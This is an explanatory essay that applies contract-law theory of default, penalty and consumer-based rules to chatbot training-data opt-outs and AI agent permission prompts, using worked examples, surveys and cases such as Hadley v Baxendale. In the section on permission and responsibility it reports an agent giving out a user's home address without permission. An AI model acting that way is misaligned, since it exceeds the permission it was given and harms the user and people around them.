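# Default Rules, Consent and Accountability in AI Training Data and AI Agent Permissions

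## What a default is, and where AI products set one

A default rule applies unless the people concerned choose otherwise. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) products set a default whenever they decide how their software will treat a user who has not stated a preference.

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, has a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". While it is on, OpenAI may use the person's conversations to train its models. The setting is on by default for personal accounts, as OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains, and OpenAI treats a user who never opens the settings menu as having agreed. OpenAI set this default, and the user can change it in a few clicks unless a parent's settings or an organisation's controls prevent it. For its business customers, OpenAI set the opposite default, so it treats a customer who does nothing as having refused.

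The other screen belongs to an AI agent, a system that carries out actions for a user. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has a Manual mode in which it stops for the user's approval before most commands and file changes. Lawyers would call the user's silence a refusal, because the command waits until the user answers. In unattended runs, the program rejects any action that needs approval and lacks it. Anthropic wrote this rule too. The user can relax it for one command or a whole session, and an employer's administrator can fix settings that the user cannot override. Whether the agent asks at all is also a default, and Anthropic has already changed it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that a second AI model would review the agent's actions in place of the user, a design known as automated review.

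### The vocabulary of contract law

Contract lawyers worked on default rules decades before anyone trained a chatbot. No contract covers everything. If a baker sues over a late flour delivery and the contract doesn't mention lateness, the judge needs some rule to decide the case. Craswell (1998), in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia entry on general theories of the field, pointed out that no legal system can avoid having such rules. Even refusing to enforce any contract with a gap in it would be a default. Craswell called defaults "not so much a choice as a logical necessity", since a legal system can choose only their content.

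The same holds for a chatbot. A conversation either enters the training data or stays out of it, so the provider (the company that offers the model or agent and sets its defaults) has a default even if nobody there thought about one. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, two law professors writing on consumer contracts, trace the economic literature on contract defaults to a single insight, that a well-designed default saves the parties the cost of drafting their own terms. In a software product, it saves the user the trouble of finding a menu, understanding it and clicking. Whether so little trouble is still enough to keep people at the default is an empirical question.

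Ayres (2012) recalled in *Regulating Opt-Out* that lawyers in the early 1980s had no accepted name for a rule that the parties could change. Scholars had borrowed the term "default rule" from computing, and a colleague asked Ayres to drop it from a conference talk because it might confuse the audience. According to Ayres, the field then worked through three questions in order: whether the parties may change a rule at all, what the rule should be if they may, and what they must do to change it.

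A *mandatory rule* applies whatever the people concerned agree. For example, an employer and a worker cannot contract for less than the minimum wage, even if the worker is willing. A *default rule* applies unless the parties agree otherwise. In American sales law, a shop that sells a kettle implicitly promises that it will do what kettles ordinarily do, but the contract can remove that promise. An *altering rule* sets out what counts as a valid departure from a default. To remove the promise about the kettle, the contract must mention "merchantability", the promise's legal name, or use a phrase such as "with all faults", and a vaguer disclaimer may fail.

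One body of law can contain both mandatory and default rules. In *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting*, a thesis on online advertising, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2014) read the consent requirement in European data protection law as a default rule, because a person can lift the restriction by agreeing. He read most of the rest of that law as mandatory. For example, a company must secure the personal data it processes even if the customer has agreed to everything.

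Software has altering rules too, and Ayres gave two examples from Microsoft programs. Windows shows an "Are you sure?" prompt before it deletes a file, so a deletion takes two steps. The mail program Outlook also requires a second click before it opens an attachment, but its confirmation window includes a box, already ticked, labelled "Always ask before opening this type of file". A user who unticks the box changes the altering rule itself, and from then on needs only one click to open files of that type.

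A permission prompt, the agent's request that the user approve one action, has the same structure as the Outlook window. The default is that the command does not run, and the click on "Yes" is the altering rule. Many prompts also offer "Yes, don't ask again", which removes the need to click in future. According to Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, this approval lasts until the end of the session for file edits, but permanently within one project folder for commands. A programmer who permanently approves a command may well have forgotten doing so a month later. Anthropic limits this risk somewhat, because a rule saved from a prompt covers only what the option named, and some prompts offer only one-time approval.

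Three further terms describe how a designer can arrange the choice. An *opt-out* treats silence as agreement, so a person must act to refuse. For example, telemarketers in the United States may call a household until it joins the do-not-call list. An *opt-in* treats silence as refusal, as with a newsletter box at an online checkout that the buyer must tick to subscribe. A *forced choice* has no default, as when the checkout page will not accept an order until the buyer picks delivery or collection. Silence still has a consequence here, because a buyer who doesn't pick gets no goods. The ChatGPT switch is an opt-out on personal accounts. The permission prompt is an opt-in for each action, and because it can hold up the whole job until someone answers, it is close to a forced choice.

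### What the user is agreeing to

A language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them to bring the program's output closer to a set of examples. When a provider trains on user data, these examples can include users' prompts, the model's replies, and any images or files that users uploaded. OpenAI says it uses a filter to mask personal information in training data, then converts the text into tokens, which are numbers that each stand for a word or part of a word. The filter lowers the chance that a model learns personal information but does not rule it out. A later stage of training uses people's judgments of answers, including user feedback, to steer the model. Authorised staff and contractors can also read chats to improve the models, unless the user has opted out. Other training data includes datasets from third-party partners, work by paid human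 trainers, and text generated by other models.

Two details of this arrangement matter for consent. First, the switch applies only to new conversations. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises to keep these out of training after a user opts out, but it makes no such promise about old ones. Second, a user who has opted out may still send an entire conversation to training by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. This makes the rating button an altering rule, and probably not everyone who presses it knows that.

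*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) uses "AI agent" for a system that joins a language model to other software so that it can run external tools. An agent's permissions concern actions instead of records, and they determine which tools it may run and on what. In Claude Code they cover reading files, editing them, running commands, fetching web pages, using connected outside tools and handing work to other agents. For each of these, the user can write a standing rule that allows a kind of action in advance, refuses it, or makes the agent ask. If rules conflict, a refusal overrides the others. The agent can read a file in the project folder without approval, but in the ask-first mode it needs approval to change one. The surrounding program, not the language model, enforces these rules. A user who types "never touch the archive" into the conversation influences what the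 model will try, but according to Anthropic, only a rule or a setting changes what the program allows.

Michael and Roesner also separate rules that a company sets for a whole product from rules that each user sets, and their example shows why a single default won't suit everyone. In it, a provider blocks its agent from sending passport details to any website except those of recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a customer who books through a small specialist travel agency, and too loose for one who wants no website, even an airline's, to have those details.

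### Permission and responsibility

A default determines whether the provider or its agent had permission. It also affects who is accountable when something goes wrong. These two functions are distinct, as a simple case shows, though people often confuse them.

Suppose an agent tidying a shared drive deletes a colleague's folder. If the agent asked first, the user clicked "Allow", and the provider can point to that click. If an automated review let the command through, the user clicked nothing, and a model chosen by the provider approved it. If the user gave a standing permission six weeks earlier, the user did click, but before the folder existed. The loss is the same in each case, but the evidence about who decided differs because of a default the user never changed.

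The default also helps to mark where the agent's fault begins. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a workshop of thirty experts in Valencia, argues that accountability presupposes a definition of a breach. Unless someone has stated what an agent may do, no one can identify a deviation or attribute a fault. Most users will not write such limits themselves, so the provider's defaults determine, for example, what counts as overreach, an agent's action that goes beyond what the user asked for. Michael and Roesner cite a *Guardian* report of September 2026 about Meta's agent Muse, which gave out a user's home address without permission and so sent a buyer to the house. Calling that a breach requires a prior rule about addresses, and the user had probably never written one.

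A user can also permit an action without being responsible for its result. Jenkins and colleagues warn against treating people as effective overseers just because the design puts them "in the loop". An overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation to judge it, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. A tired user who approves a long command without understanding it meets few of these conditions. The user's click may count as consent to the action and still be a poor reason to make them bear the loss. Similarly, even if a user's silence counts as consent to training on their chats, the provider still has a duty under European law to secure the data.

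Responsibility is harder to assign because many parties contribute to the result. These include the provider, the user, and sometimes an employer's administrator between them. Behind the provider, Jenkins and colleagues count the makers of the underlying model, of the software that directs it, and of the plug-in tools, any of whom may hold the logs that an investigator would need. There are also third parties who never saw a settings menu, such as a person whose writing someone else pastes into a chat, or a person who receives an email that an agent wrote.

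In contract theory, a default that affects third parties raises the question of whose agreement is needed to change it. Ayres illustrates this with telephone calls. California law lets a person record a confidential call only if everyone on the line consents, whereas in New York one party's consent is enough. The design of the ChatGPT switch resembles the New York rule, because a user who pastes in a friend's letter also decides for the friend, whatever legal rights the friend may have.

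### Where the comparison with contract is loose

In the standard case of contract theory, a legislature or court writes the default, and two parties then bargain with that rule in place. With ChatGPT or Claude Code, the provider writes the default and also designs the way to opt out, including where the switch appears and what the button says. Ayres noted that changing a contract usually requires all parties to agree, while a software user can change a setting alone. But the provider can also change the default alone, by releasing a new version. Much of the theory is therefore advice to lawmakers, and one should not expect companies to follow it unprompted. OpenAI's rule for business customers may be a partial exception, presumably because many of them would not buy the product on other terms.

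A judge applies a contract default to one case, after a dispute has arisen and with both sides present, whereas software applies its default to everyone immediately, mostly without anyone noticing.

The comparison is loosest for people whose work reaches a training set from the open web. A website owner may never have dealt with the AI developer, so there is no contract for a default to complete. In the European Union, a statute sets an opt-out rule instead. Lawenda (2026) explains in *Who sets the consent signal?* that the law permits text and data mining of lawfully accessible content unless the rightholder has reserved that use in machine-readable form. One way to do this is with a line in the site's robots.txt file, which tells automated crawlers what they may fetch. But the person who runs a site often does not own the rights in what appears on it, and hosting companies and shop platforms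 often write the line for thousands of sites at once. A refusal on a website, or the lack of one, may therefore not reflect what either the author or the site's owner wants.

There are three views on how to choose defaults in these conditions. Some favour a majoritarian default, which is what most of the people concerned would have chosen, so that few of them need to act. Others favour a penalty default, which is set against the provider's interest so that a provider who wants the data, or more freedom for its agent, has to ask and give reasons. A third group does not trust silence as a sign of consent, and would either make the user choose or impose a mandatory rule that neither the user nor the provider can change.

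The disagreement is about five questions. Do people leave defaults in place, or do companies steer them away from those defaults? Does a user's or website owner's silence count as consent to training? How much do developers lose when people must opt in? Do permission prompts protect the users who answer them? Who is responsible when an agent does harm under a permission that nobody actively gave?

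## The case for the default most people would choose

The flour contract doesn't mention lateness, so a judge who wants a majoritarian default asks what the baker and the miller would have written if they had discussed late deliveries. If a late delivery costs the baker 50 and the miller could guarantee punctuality for 20, they would probably have agreed on a guarantee, since the baker could pay 30 extra for it and both would be better off. So the judge would read a guarantee into the contract.

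Under the hypothetical-bargain test, the default is the term the parties would have chosen. Craswell explains that this term is usually also the most efficient one, because both parties gain from making the deal as valuable as possible. He notes that it may not be the best term if it affects outsiders or if the parties are badly informed.

Craswell gives two reasons for lawmakers to supply the term most parties want. Sometimes a term isn't worth writing, as when it covers a very unlikely mishap. The parties will then leave any default in place, so it should be the one most of them want. In other cases, writing a term is only a nuisance. Parties who dislike the default will change it, so a popular default saves the most trouble.

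### A worked example

Imagine 1,000 users of a chatbot, of whom 700 would accept training on their chats and 300 would refuse. Changing the setting costs anyone 1 unit of trouble. A refuser whose chats go into training loses 5. An accepter whose chats stay out loses 2, perhaps because the next model will be a little worse at the kind of work she does. The total cost of a default is then:

total cost = (people who switch × cost of switching) + (people left with the wrong setting × their loss)

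| | Opt-out (training on) | Opt-in (training off) |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with the wrong setting switches | 300 × 1 = 300 | 700 × 1 = 700 |
| One in ten of them switches | 30 × 1 + 270 × 5 = 1,380 | 70 × 1 + 630 × 2 = 1,330 |

In Craswell's nuisance case, everyone who wants a different setting switches, so nobody ends up with the wrong one. The only drawback is the trouble of switching, which is the same for each person. The better default is therefore the one the majority prefers, because fewer people then have to switch.

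When few people switch, most of those who dislike the default keep it anyway, so the best default depends on how much they lose. The 300 refusers stand to lose 1,500 in total (300 × 5) if the default is acceptance, and the 700 accepters stand to lose 1,400 (700 × 2) if it is refusal. The default that suits the minority now leads to a slightly smaller total loss. "Majoritarian" is therefore a somewhat misleading name for the economic version of the view, which favours the majority only if the minority doesn't care a great deal more.

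The two defaults produce the same total loss, 1,260, when one in five people switches. Above that rate the loss is smaller under opt-out, and below it the loss is smaller under opt-in. A later section examines the evidence on how many people switch, but the other numbers matter as much. If a refuser loses 4 instead of 5, opt-out produces the smaller loss at every rate of switching. The two groups also seem unlikely to switch equally often, since a refuser saves 4 by switching and an accepter saves only 1. If three in ten refusers switch but only one in ten accepters, the total loss is 1,140 under opt-out and 1,330 under opt-in. Craswell, following a 1989 article by Ayres and Gertner, makes the related point that when the cost of switching differs from person to person, counting how many people prefer each default does not identify the best one.

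### Applying the view to training and to agents

One user's chats make almost no difference to a model, and for most chats the downside for that user may be small too. Together, millions of users' chats can show a developer where the model misinterprets requests or stops too early, and everyone who uses the next version benefits, including those who didn't share theirs. It is uncertain how much a developer would lose without these chats, but suppose the gain is real. A person might then want a model trained on everybody's chats and still turn off training on her own, because the model will be about as good without them. If enough people reason this way, they all get a worse model.

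A defender of opt-out can therefore argue that the hypothetical bargain should set one rule for all users, and that many people who would refuse training on their own data would vote for training as a general rule. I think this is the best argument for the training default. It builds on Craswell's exception for outsiders, because users who each decide for themselves don't account for the benefit to everyone else. But they also don't account for harm to third parties, such as the friend whose letter a user pastes into a chat.

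People use agents to save themselves work, and an agent that stops at every step of booking a train hands part of that work back. *A Bargaining Power Theory of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar, 2009) gives the example of a parent who tells a child to mow the lawn without specifying the front yard or both yards. If the parent meant both, the child should have known, and the parent is spared the trouble of spelling it out. By the same reasoning, an agent should treat a short instruction as permission for whatever most users who gave it would have meant.

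Suppose a user would approve 98 of every 100 commands. An agent that always asks makes the user answer 100 prompts to stop two commands. Even if the user catches both, asking is worthwhile only if each would have done harm that outweighs the trouble of answering 50 prompts. A command that lists the files in a folder would not do that much harm, but one that deletes them might. The majoritarian view therefore supports different defaults for different kinds of action, which Craswell calls tailoring, rather than an agent that never asks. He warns that tailored rules are more complex to write and that their application is hard to predict when they rely on vague standards. Users have much the same difficulty when they can't tell which commands will trigger a prompt.

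Some evidence also suggests that people are warier of agents than this argument assumes. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users for *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*. On average, respondents were unwilling to give a chatbot access to their email, search history or device, even for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. Many useful agents need that kind of access. But the question was about granting access, and someone who has already connected an agent to her inbox may still prefer that it not ask about every message.

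### Whose majority counts

The 1,000-user example counted only users, but the standard hypothetical bargain also includes the provider, which gains something from each user whose chats it can train on. When one in ten switches, the opt-out leaves 970 users in the training data (270 of them unwilling) and the opt-in only 70. Opt-in was better for the users by 50. The provider's gain from the extra 900 people outweighs this if it exceeds about 0.06 per person, a small fraction of the trouble of changing a setting. In this example, at least, whether we count the provider matters more than anything the users do.

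A default that counts both sides' preferences is easiest to defend between merchants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Autonomy Defaults in Contract Law* (2024) recommends majoritarian defaults for legally sophisticated parties in similar positions who "just want to get wealthier". That recommendation does not cover a chatbot user and a company with hundreds of millions of customers, because they are not in similar positions.

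Ben-Shahar's theory takes this inequality into account. He points out that some terms only divide the value of a deal and don't change it. If a sales contract doesn't say when the buyer must pay, the parties have no joint will for a court to discover, because earlier payment helps the seller about as much as it hurts the buyer. What they would have agreed on depends on who had more bargaining power, so Ben-Shahar proposes filling such a gap with a term that favours the stronger party. For example, car makers' contracts with parts suppliers often leave open the price of replacement parts. A court that split the profit evenly would be imposing a deal that the car maker would never have signed.

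Ben-Shahar defends defaults that favor the stronger party because they reduce transaction costs, and he doesn't claim that they are fair. If the default goes against the stronger party, that party will write the opposite into the contract, and both sides will have wasted effort. He adds that a default favoring the stronger party spares the weaker one the humiliation of having the term openly dictated to it.

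A term allowing training on chats only partly concerns how the deal's value is divided. Training can also change the total value, if it produces better models. Who should receive that value, for instance through a lower price, is a question of division, and there Ben-Shahar's theory would tend to favour the provider, which writes the terms and offers them to everyone unchanged.

But one of Ben-Shahar's own qualifications could reverse that result. Sometimes a stronger party leaves an issue open because raising it would alert the other side, who would then refuse. In that case the gap suggests that the stronger party lacked the power to win the term, and a court that filled the gap in its favour would distort the bargain. A provider may put training in a settings menu instead of asking about it at sign-up because too many people would say no. Ben-Shahar also cautions against treating a take-it-or-leave-it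 offer as proof of bargaining power. The argument is also risky in practice, since a company that told a court it could have dictated any term might lose the court's sympathy and invite an antitrust case.

### Can anyone know what the parties would have chosen?

Every version of the majoritarian view needs someone to work out what people would have agreed to. Schwartz and Scott, in *The Common Law of Contract and the Default Rule Project* (2016), doubt that the drafters of general rules can do this. They argue that the old common-law defaults survived because they work in almost any context. To apply the usual measure of damages, for instance, a court needs to know only the market price and the contract price. Later drafters could not get the local knowledge needed to write efficient rules for particular trades, so they offered broad standards, which commercial parties contract out of.

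In *Democratic Defaults* (2026), Stone agrees that the efficiency argument is unlikely to work when parties differ enough. She still supports majoritarian defaults because parties can learn from them what is typical and use them as a neutral starting point for working out together what would be just. That reason is hard to apply to a chatbot, since users and providers don't deliberate together about settings.

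Schwartz and Scott's objection is probably weaker for software than for statutes. A provider sees how many users change a setting, and it could ask a random sample of them to choose with no default. It therefore has better information than any legislature about what most users would choose, but it also has an interest in the answer.

Recent experimental evidence is more encouraging about hypothetical bargains in general. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked readers to predict it. Lay people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance, and practising lawyers 59% of the time. Language models, given only the rest of the contract, were right 88% of the time. They were almost perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something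 unusual. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote other clauses, the predictions shifted to match the bargaining leverage the new wording implied, which fits Ben-Shahar's claim that real bargains reflect power.

So a hypothetical bargain is often more than a judge's guess. The experiment worked because the parties had actually agreed on a term, which the researchers could hide and then compare with the prediction. But nobody negotiated the training setting in a consumer chatbot, so there is no agreed term to check a prediction against. A model asked what users and providers would have agreed to might just repeat the terms that providers usually write.

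### Counting only consumers

Strahilevitz and Luguri (2019), in *Consumertarian Default Rules*, propose setting defaults without considering what the company would have wanted. A consumertarian default is the term that most consumers expect or, in another version, the term that most would prefer. Their main argument is that consumers' views are easier to establish than a company's. A company's departments may disagree, and once a case reaches court, the company may not want to admit that it would have accepted a generous term. Surveying consumers is simpler, and Strahilevitz and Luguri estimate that leaving out the company roughly halves the work of finding the right default. The proposal is also a kind of penalty default, because the company writes the contract and can most easily fix a gap it dislikes.

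A default based on people's expectations can permit data practices that one based on their preferences would forbid. Strahilevitz and Luguri surveyed 1,955 American adults, asking some what companies are allowed to do with customers' data and others what companies should be allowed to do. Among those asked about the phone company Verizon, 65% of the first group said it is allowed to store customers' locations, and 65% of the second group said it should not be. For the genetic-testing company 23andMe, 74% said it is allowed to store genetic information, but only 23% said it should be.

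Strahilevitz and Luguri find either version defensible, though they think expectations fit existing law better. For AI training, I think expectations are the worse guide. If every provider trains on chats and newspapers report it, people will come to expect it, and the default will then follow the providers' practice whatever users think of it. Strahilevitz has answered the general charge of circularity with earlier research, in which Americans' privacy expectations stayed fairly stable after large changes in the law. But he and Luguri accept that companies' practices sometimes change expectations.

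Preferences have a different weakness, because people can say they want something without having to pay for it. Strahilevitz and Luguri discuss a car-rental customer who wants her husband to be able to drive too. If allowing this costs the company $10 a day and customers would pay only $5, most will say they want the right but would not buy it. A user who wants a chatbot that is free and doesn't train on their data may be in the same position.

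### What people say about AI training

In the surveys from 2025 and 2026, most people disliked the idea of AI being trained on their personal data. noyb (2025), an Austrian privacy group, commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 users of Meta's social networks in Germany, and found that 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their personal data. MLex's *Meta's AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) adds that 66% said they did not want this. Another 27% had not heard of Meta's plans. These shares add up to 100%, so the survey may have recorded preferences only for people who knew about the plans. If so, about one in ten of those people were in favour.

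In the United States, DuckDuckGo's *Survey* of 1,944 adults in June 2026 found that 58% were uncomfortable with companies using their conversations to train AI, and 30% were very uncomfortable. Advanced Television (2026) reported a similar figure, 59%, from a study by Usercentrics, which sells consent-management software.

All three sponsors have an interest in the result. noyb was threatening Meta with legal action, and DuckDuckGo offers a private chatbot. The German survey was also about years of social media data, which people may regard differently from chats. Still, these surveys would have to be very inaccurate for a majority to favour training.

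Suppose, then, that the split in the worked example is reversed, with 300 accepters and 700 refusers. Users now lose less under opt-in, whether everyone switches (300 against 700) or only one in ten does (570 against 3,220). With one in ten switching, the provider would have to gain nearly 3 per person, instead of 0.06, for opt-out to be better overall. A majoritarian who takes the surveys at face value and counts only users should therefore support opt-in.

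It is less clear how far to take these survey answers at face value. "Uncomfortable" is weaker than "refuse", and neither survey asked what people would give up to avoid training. Strahilevitz and Luguri asked people whether they would pay extra for a smart speaker that would not share personal information with other companies. About 38% said they would, offering an average of $58 to $79 on top of a price of about $150. Those willing to pay were a substantial minority, but well short of the share who objected to the sharing, and they were not spending real money.

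What people do also seems to conflict with what they say. In the survey by Tran and colleagues, 82% called chatbot conversations sensitive or highly sensitive, yet 47% had discussed their health with ChatGPT and 35% their finances. But these disclosures are weak evidence of whether people would agree to training. A man who describes a rash to a chatbot wants advice about the rash, and he may not know that chatbots train on conversations. In DuckDuckGo's survey, 53% of respondents did not know, or were not sure, that most chatbots do so by default, which brings them under Craswell's exception for badly informed parties.

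Tran and colleagues also tested which features of data sharing affect whether people accept it. Each respondent rated 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with an organisation for a purpose such as training future models or personalising advertising. The purpose and the recipient made no detectable difference. Asking for consent, anonymising the data and removing personal details all made the sharing more acceptable. This poses a difficulty for the majoritarian view, which treats being asked as a burden that a good default avoids. If many people mind not having been asked, a provider can't satisfy them just by guessing their answer correctly.

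### What business customers get

Critics of opt-out can also use the hypothetical bargain to argue against the default that providers give consumers, and this argument doesn't depend on surveys. Business customers have lawyers and can often switch providers, and OpenAI, for example, does not train on their data by default. S&P Global (2026) observed that organisations have ample reason to keep sensitive data away from language models, while consumers may not have the same choice. If customers who understand the issue and can bargain get a no-training term, perhaps consumers would have got one too if they had been as well informed and had as much bargaining power.

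We can learn little from the consumer market about what informed people want. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) examined the privacy policies of six leading American developers and found that all six used chats for training. Anthropic had announced its change to an opt-out in August 2025, and Google and Meta gave no clear way to opt out. Consumers who disliked training therefore could not easily show it by moving to another large provider.

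The business default shows that a provider can offer its service profitably enough without training on those customers' chats, but it is weaker evidence about what consumers would choose. A law firm's chats may contain clients' secrets, and a leak could lead to a lawsuit, so in the worked example's terms the firm might lose 50 from a wrong setting where an ordinary user loses 5. Businesses also pay for the service, whereas someone on a free plan might accept training in exchange for it. The manager who signs the contract is often not the person using the service, so the no-training term reflects the company's interests more than its employees' feelings about privacy.

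On Ben-Shahar's theory, both defaults could also reflect bargaining power, with businesses strong enough to keep their data and consumers too weak to do so. If so, the business term shows what consumers would have got with more power, but on his theory that is no reason to give it to them. OpenAI may also have adopted the business term to avoid negotiating the same point with every corporate customer, which would make it a majoritarian default of the most traditional kind.

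The two groups differ in stakes, price, information and power, so comparing them can't show which of these explains why their terms differ. It would be more informative to offer well-informed individual users the same chatbot at two prices, one with training on their data and one without, and see which they buy.

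## The case for a default that makes the better-informed party speak

A hypothetical bargain assumes that the parties know what they are agreeing to, but many chatbot users don't know that their conversations may train a model. A lawmaker could try to guess what these users would want if they did know. In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed using the default to inform people instead. They argued that the law should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party dislikes, so that this party has to raise the subject to avoid it. They called this a penalty default, but others call it an information-forcing default, which is perhaps clearer because the aim is disclosure.

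The argument for this default starts from why contracts have gaps. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, summarises the two usual reasons. The first is the cost of writing terms, which a majoritarian default is meant to save. The second is that one party may leave a gap on purpose, because it knows something the other doesn't and would get a worse deal by mentioning it. That party loses nothing by keeping quiet if the judge fills the gap with a reasonable term, but if the judge chooses a term the party dislikes, the next party in that position will speak up before signing.

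Craswell separates two things that a party might keep to itself. One is what the law says. Suppose a seller who breaks a contract owes only a small payment by default, and the seller knows this but the buyer believes the payment is large. The buyer then won't bargain for a larger payment and may buy too little insurance. If the law instead makes the large payment the default, the buyer's belief is correct whenever the seller leaves that default in place. If the seller writes a smaller payment into the contract, the buyer will learn of it as long as she notices the clause.

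A party might also hide a fact about itself, such as how much it stands to lose. The standard example is an English case about a flour mill.

### The miller's broken shaft

In *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), the crankshaft of a mill in Gloucester broke, and the owners hired a carrier to take it to engineers in Greenwich to use as the pattern for a new one. The carrier delivered it several days late. The owners had no spare, so the mill stood idle in the meantime, and they sued for the lost profits.

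The court held that the jury should not have counted those profits. A party that breaks a contract must pay for the losses that ordinarily follow from such a breach, and for any others that both sides could have foreseen when they made the deal. A carrier could reasonably suppose that a miller had a second shaft. *Contract Remedies* (Posner, 1997), an encyclopedia entry, discusses the *Hadley* rule among the rules that give the victim of a breach less than full compensation.

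Ayres and Gertner saw a use for this shortfall. The miller knows that the mill has stopped, and the carrier doesn't. If the miller says nothing, he will bear the unusual loss alone, so he has a reason to speak up. The carrier can then send the shaft by a faster route and charge more for it, or refuse the risk, in which case the miller can look for insurance. The miller only has to tell the carrier about the mill. As Boardman points out, nobody expects him to negotiate a clause that abolishes the *Hadley* rule.

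### A worked example

Imagine 100 shippers who each send one parcel. A late delivery would cause a loss of 100 for each of 90 shippers and 1,000 for each of the other 10. Every parcel has a 10% chance of being late, and the carrier can remove that chance by spending 30. This is worth doing for a high-loss parcel, where it prevents an expected loss of 100, but not for an ordinary one, where it prevents an expected loss of 10. Only the shippers know which kind of parcel they have. Carriers compete, so prices equal costs. The figures exclude the costs of ordinary carriage.

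Suppose first that the carrier must pay every loss in full and charges everyone the same price. The average expected loss is 19, which is less than 30, so the carrier takes no precautions and charges 19. The total cost is 1,900. A high-loss shipper has no reason to reveal her situation, because she pays only 19 and is fully compensated if her parcel is late. If she did reveal it, the carrier would take the precaution and charge her 30, and she would also lose time and trouble worth 5. Each ordinary shipper pays 9 too much, which subsidises the high-loss shippers who stay silent.

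Now suppose that liability stops at 100 unless the shipper discloses a larger stake beforehand. A high-loss shipper who says nothing pays only 10, but she bears an expected loss of 90 that nobody will make good, so silence costs her 100. Disclosure costs her 35. In general, she will speak if:

chance of loss × extra compensation > extra price + cost of speaking

The condition holds here (90 > 20 + 5), so all ten disclose. The carrier spends 30 on each of their parcels and nothing extra on the rest, and the total cost falls to 1,250. A carrier that knew everything from the start could lower it only to 1,200.

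The *Hadley* rule compares less favourably if the carrier can vary its prices. Schwartz and Scott use a similar shipping model to show that either liability rule may bring out the information, depending on the numbers. Suppose the carrier in this example must still pay every loss by default but offers a price of 10 to any shipper who accepts a liability limit of 100. An ordinary shipper saves 9 by spending 5 on the paperwork. The 90 ordinary shippers therefore accept the limit, and the carrier can infer that anyone who stays silent has a lot at stake.

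| | Full liability, one price | Liability limited to 100 unless the shipper discloses | Full liability, discount for accepting a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 ordinary shippers | 90 × 10 = 900 | 90 × 10 = 900 | 90 × (10 + 5) = 1,350 |
| 10 high-loss shippers | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 10 × (30 + 5) = 350 | 10 × 30 = 300 |
| Total cost | 1,900 | 1,250 | 1,650 |

Full liability now reveals the same information, but 90 shippers have to speak instead of 10. Schwartz and Scott conclude that, other things equal, the default should make the smaller group speak. If there were 90 high-loss shippers and 10 ordinary ones, the *Hadley* limit would cost 3,250 and full liability with the discount only 2,850. So a lawmaker needs to know how many shippers of each kind there are, what precautions cost and how much trouble it is to speak. The answers will differ between railways, lorries and aircraft. Schwartz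 and Scott's doubts about the drafters of majoritarian defaults therefore also apply to the drafters of penalty defaults.

*On the Rationale for Penalty Default Rules* (Maskin, 2006) questions whether the penalty is needed. In the alternative that Schwartz and Scott take from Maskin, the carrier compensates everyone in full and gives a small discount to any shipper who states what is at stake. The discount is the same whatever the answer, so nobody gains by lying, and the carrier learns what each shipper has at stake. This works well if answering costs almost nothing. If it costs each of the 100 shippers 5, the total is 1,700, which is worse than under the *Hadley* rule.

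Adler (1999), in *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale*, objected that the theory treats losses as certain, when real shippers know only the chances. A shipper whose parcels often cause some loss may keep quiet even under a liability limit, because asking for more cover would mark her as a bad risk and raise the price of the first 100 as well. Adler didn't want to abandon the theory, though, and wrote in *Hadley Reprise* that penalty defaults are efficient in fewer circumstances than people had understood.

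A harsher penalty isn't always better, either. Bar-Gill's *Quantifying Foreseeability* used a model where buyers' losses vary continuously and found that the best limit on damages is well above the average buyer's loss when communication is easy.

Craswell also raises the risk that people will forget to contract around a default that nobody meant them to keep. If five of the ten high-loss shippers forget, the total cost in the example rises from 1,250 to 1,575. If all ten forget, it returns to 1,900, and those ten now bear a loss that all the shippers used to share.

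### Does contract law contain any penalty defaults?

By Boardman's count, about twenty articles had taken penalty defaults as a central topic by 2006. Posner (2006) replied in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law* that such rules don't exist, and called the penalty default a "theoretical curiosity".

Boardman sets out the framework behind this, in which Posner divides a court's work on a contract into five stages: checking the formalities, confirming that the parties consented, interpreting the contract, filling any gap, and awarding a remedy. Only a rule for filling gaps is a default rule, and some supposed penalty defaults seem to belong to another stage, such as interpretation. Posner also noted that an ordinary majoritarian default brings out information too, since people with unusual wishes must speak up to change it. On that reasoning, *Hadley* might be a majoritarian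 rule, since the limit of 100 in the worked example suits 90 out of 100 shippers. *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale* (Geis, 2005) treats the majoritarian and penalty-default accounts as two separate solutions to the case.

Ayres (2006) replied in *Ya-Huh*. He accepted that *Hadley* "is not the cleanest example", because most shippers may be content with the limit. He also accepted that the contrast between the two kinds of default disappears if one asks what people would choose before knowing which kind of shipper they would be, since they might well vote for a rule that stops a few from hiding what they know. But he held that a rule can count as a penalty default because of its effect on information, whatever its makers intended. One of his examples was a Wisconsin statute that sets a default interest rate for consumer loans, so that a lender who wants to charge more has to say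 so.

Schwartz and Scott thought this definition too broad, because people reveal something whenever they change a default rule. They would ask whether the disclosure helps someone perform the contract better, as when a carrier takes more care with a parcel. This test seems more useful. A lender who states a higher rate tells the borrower something, but the loan may go ahead exactly as before.

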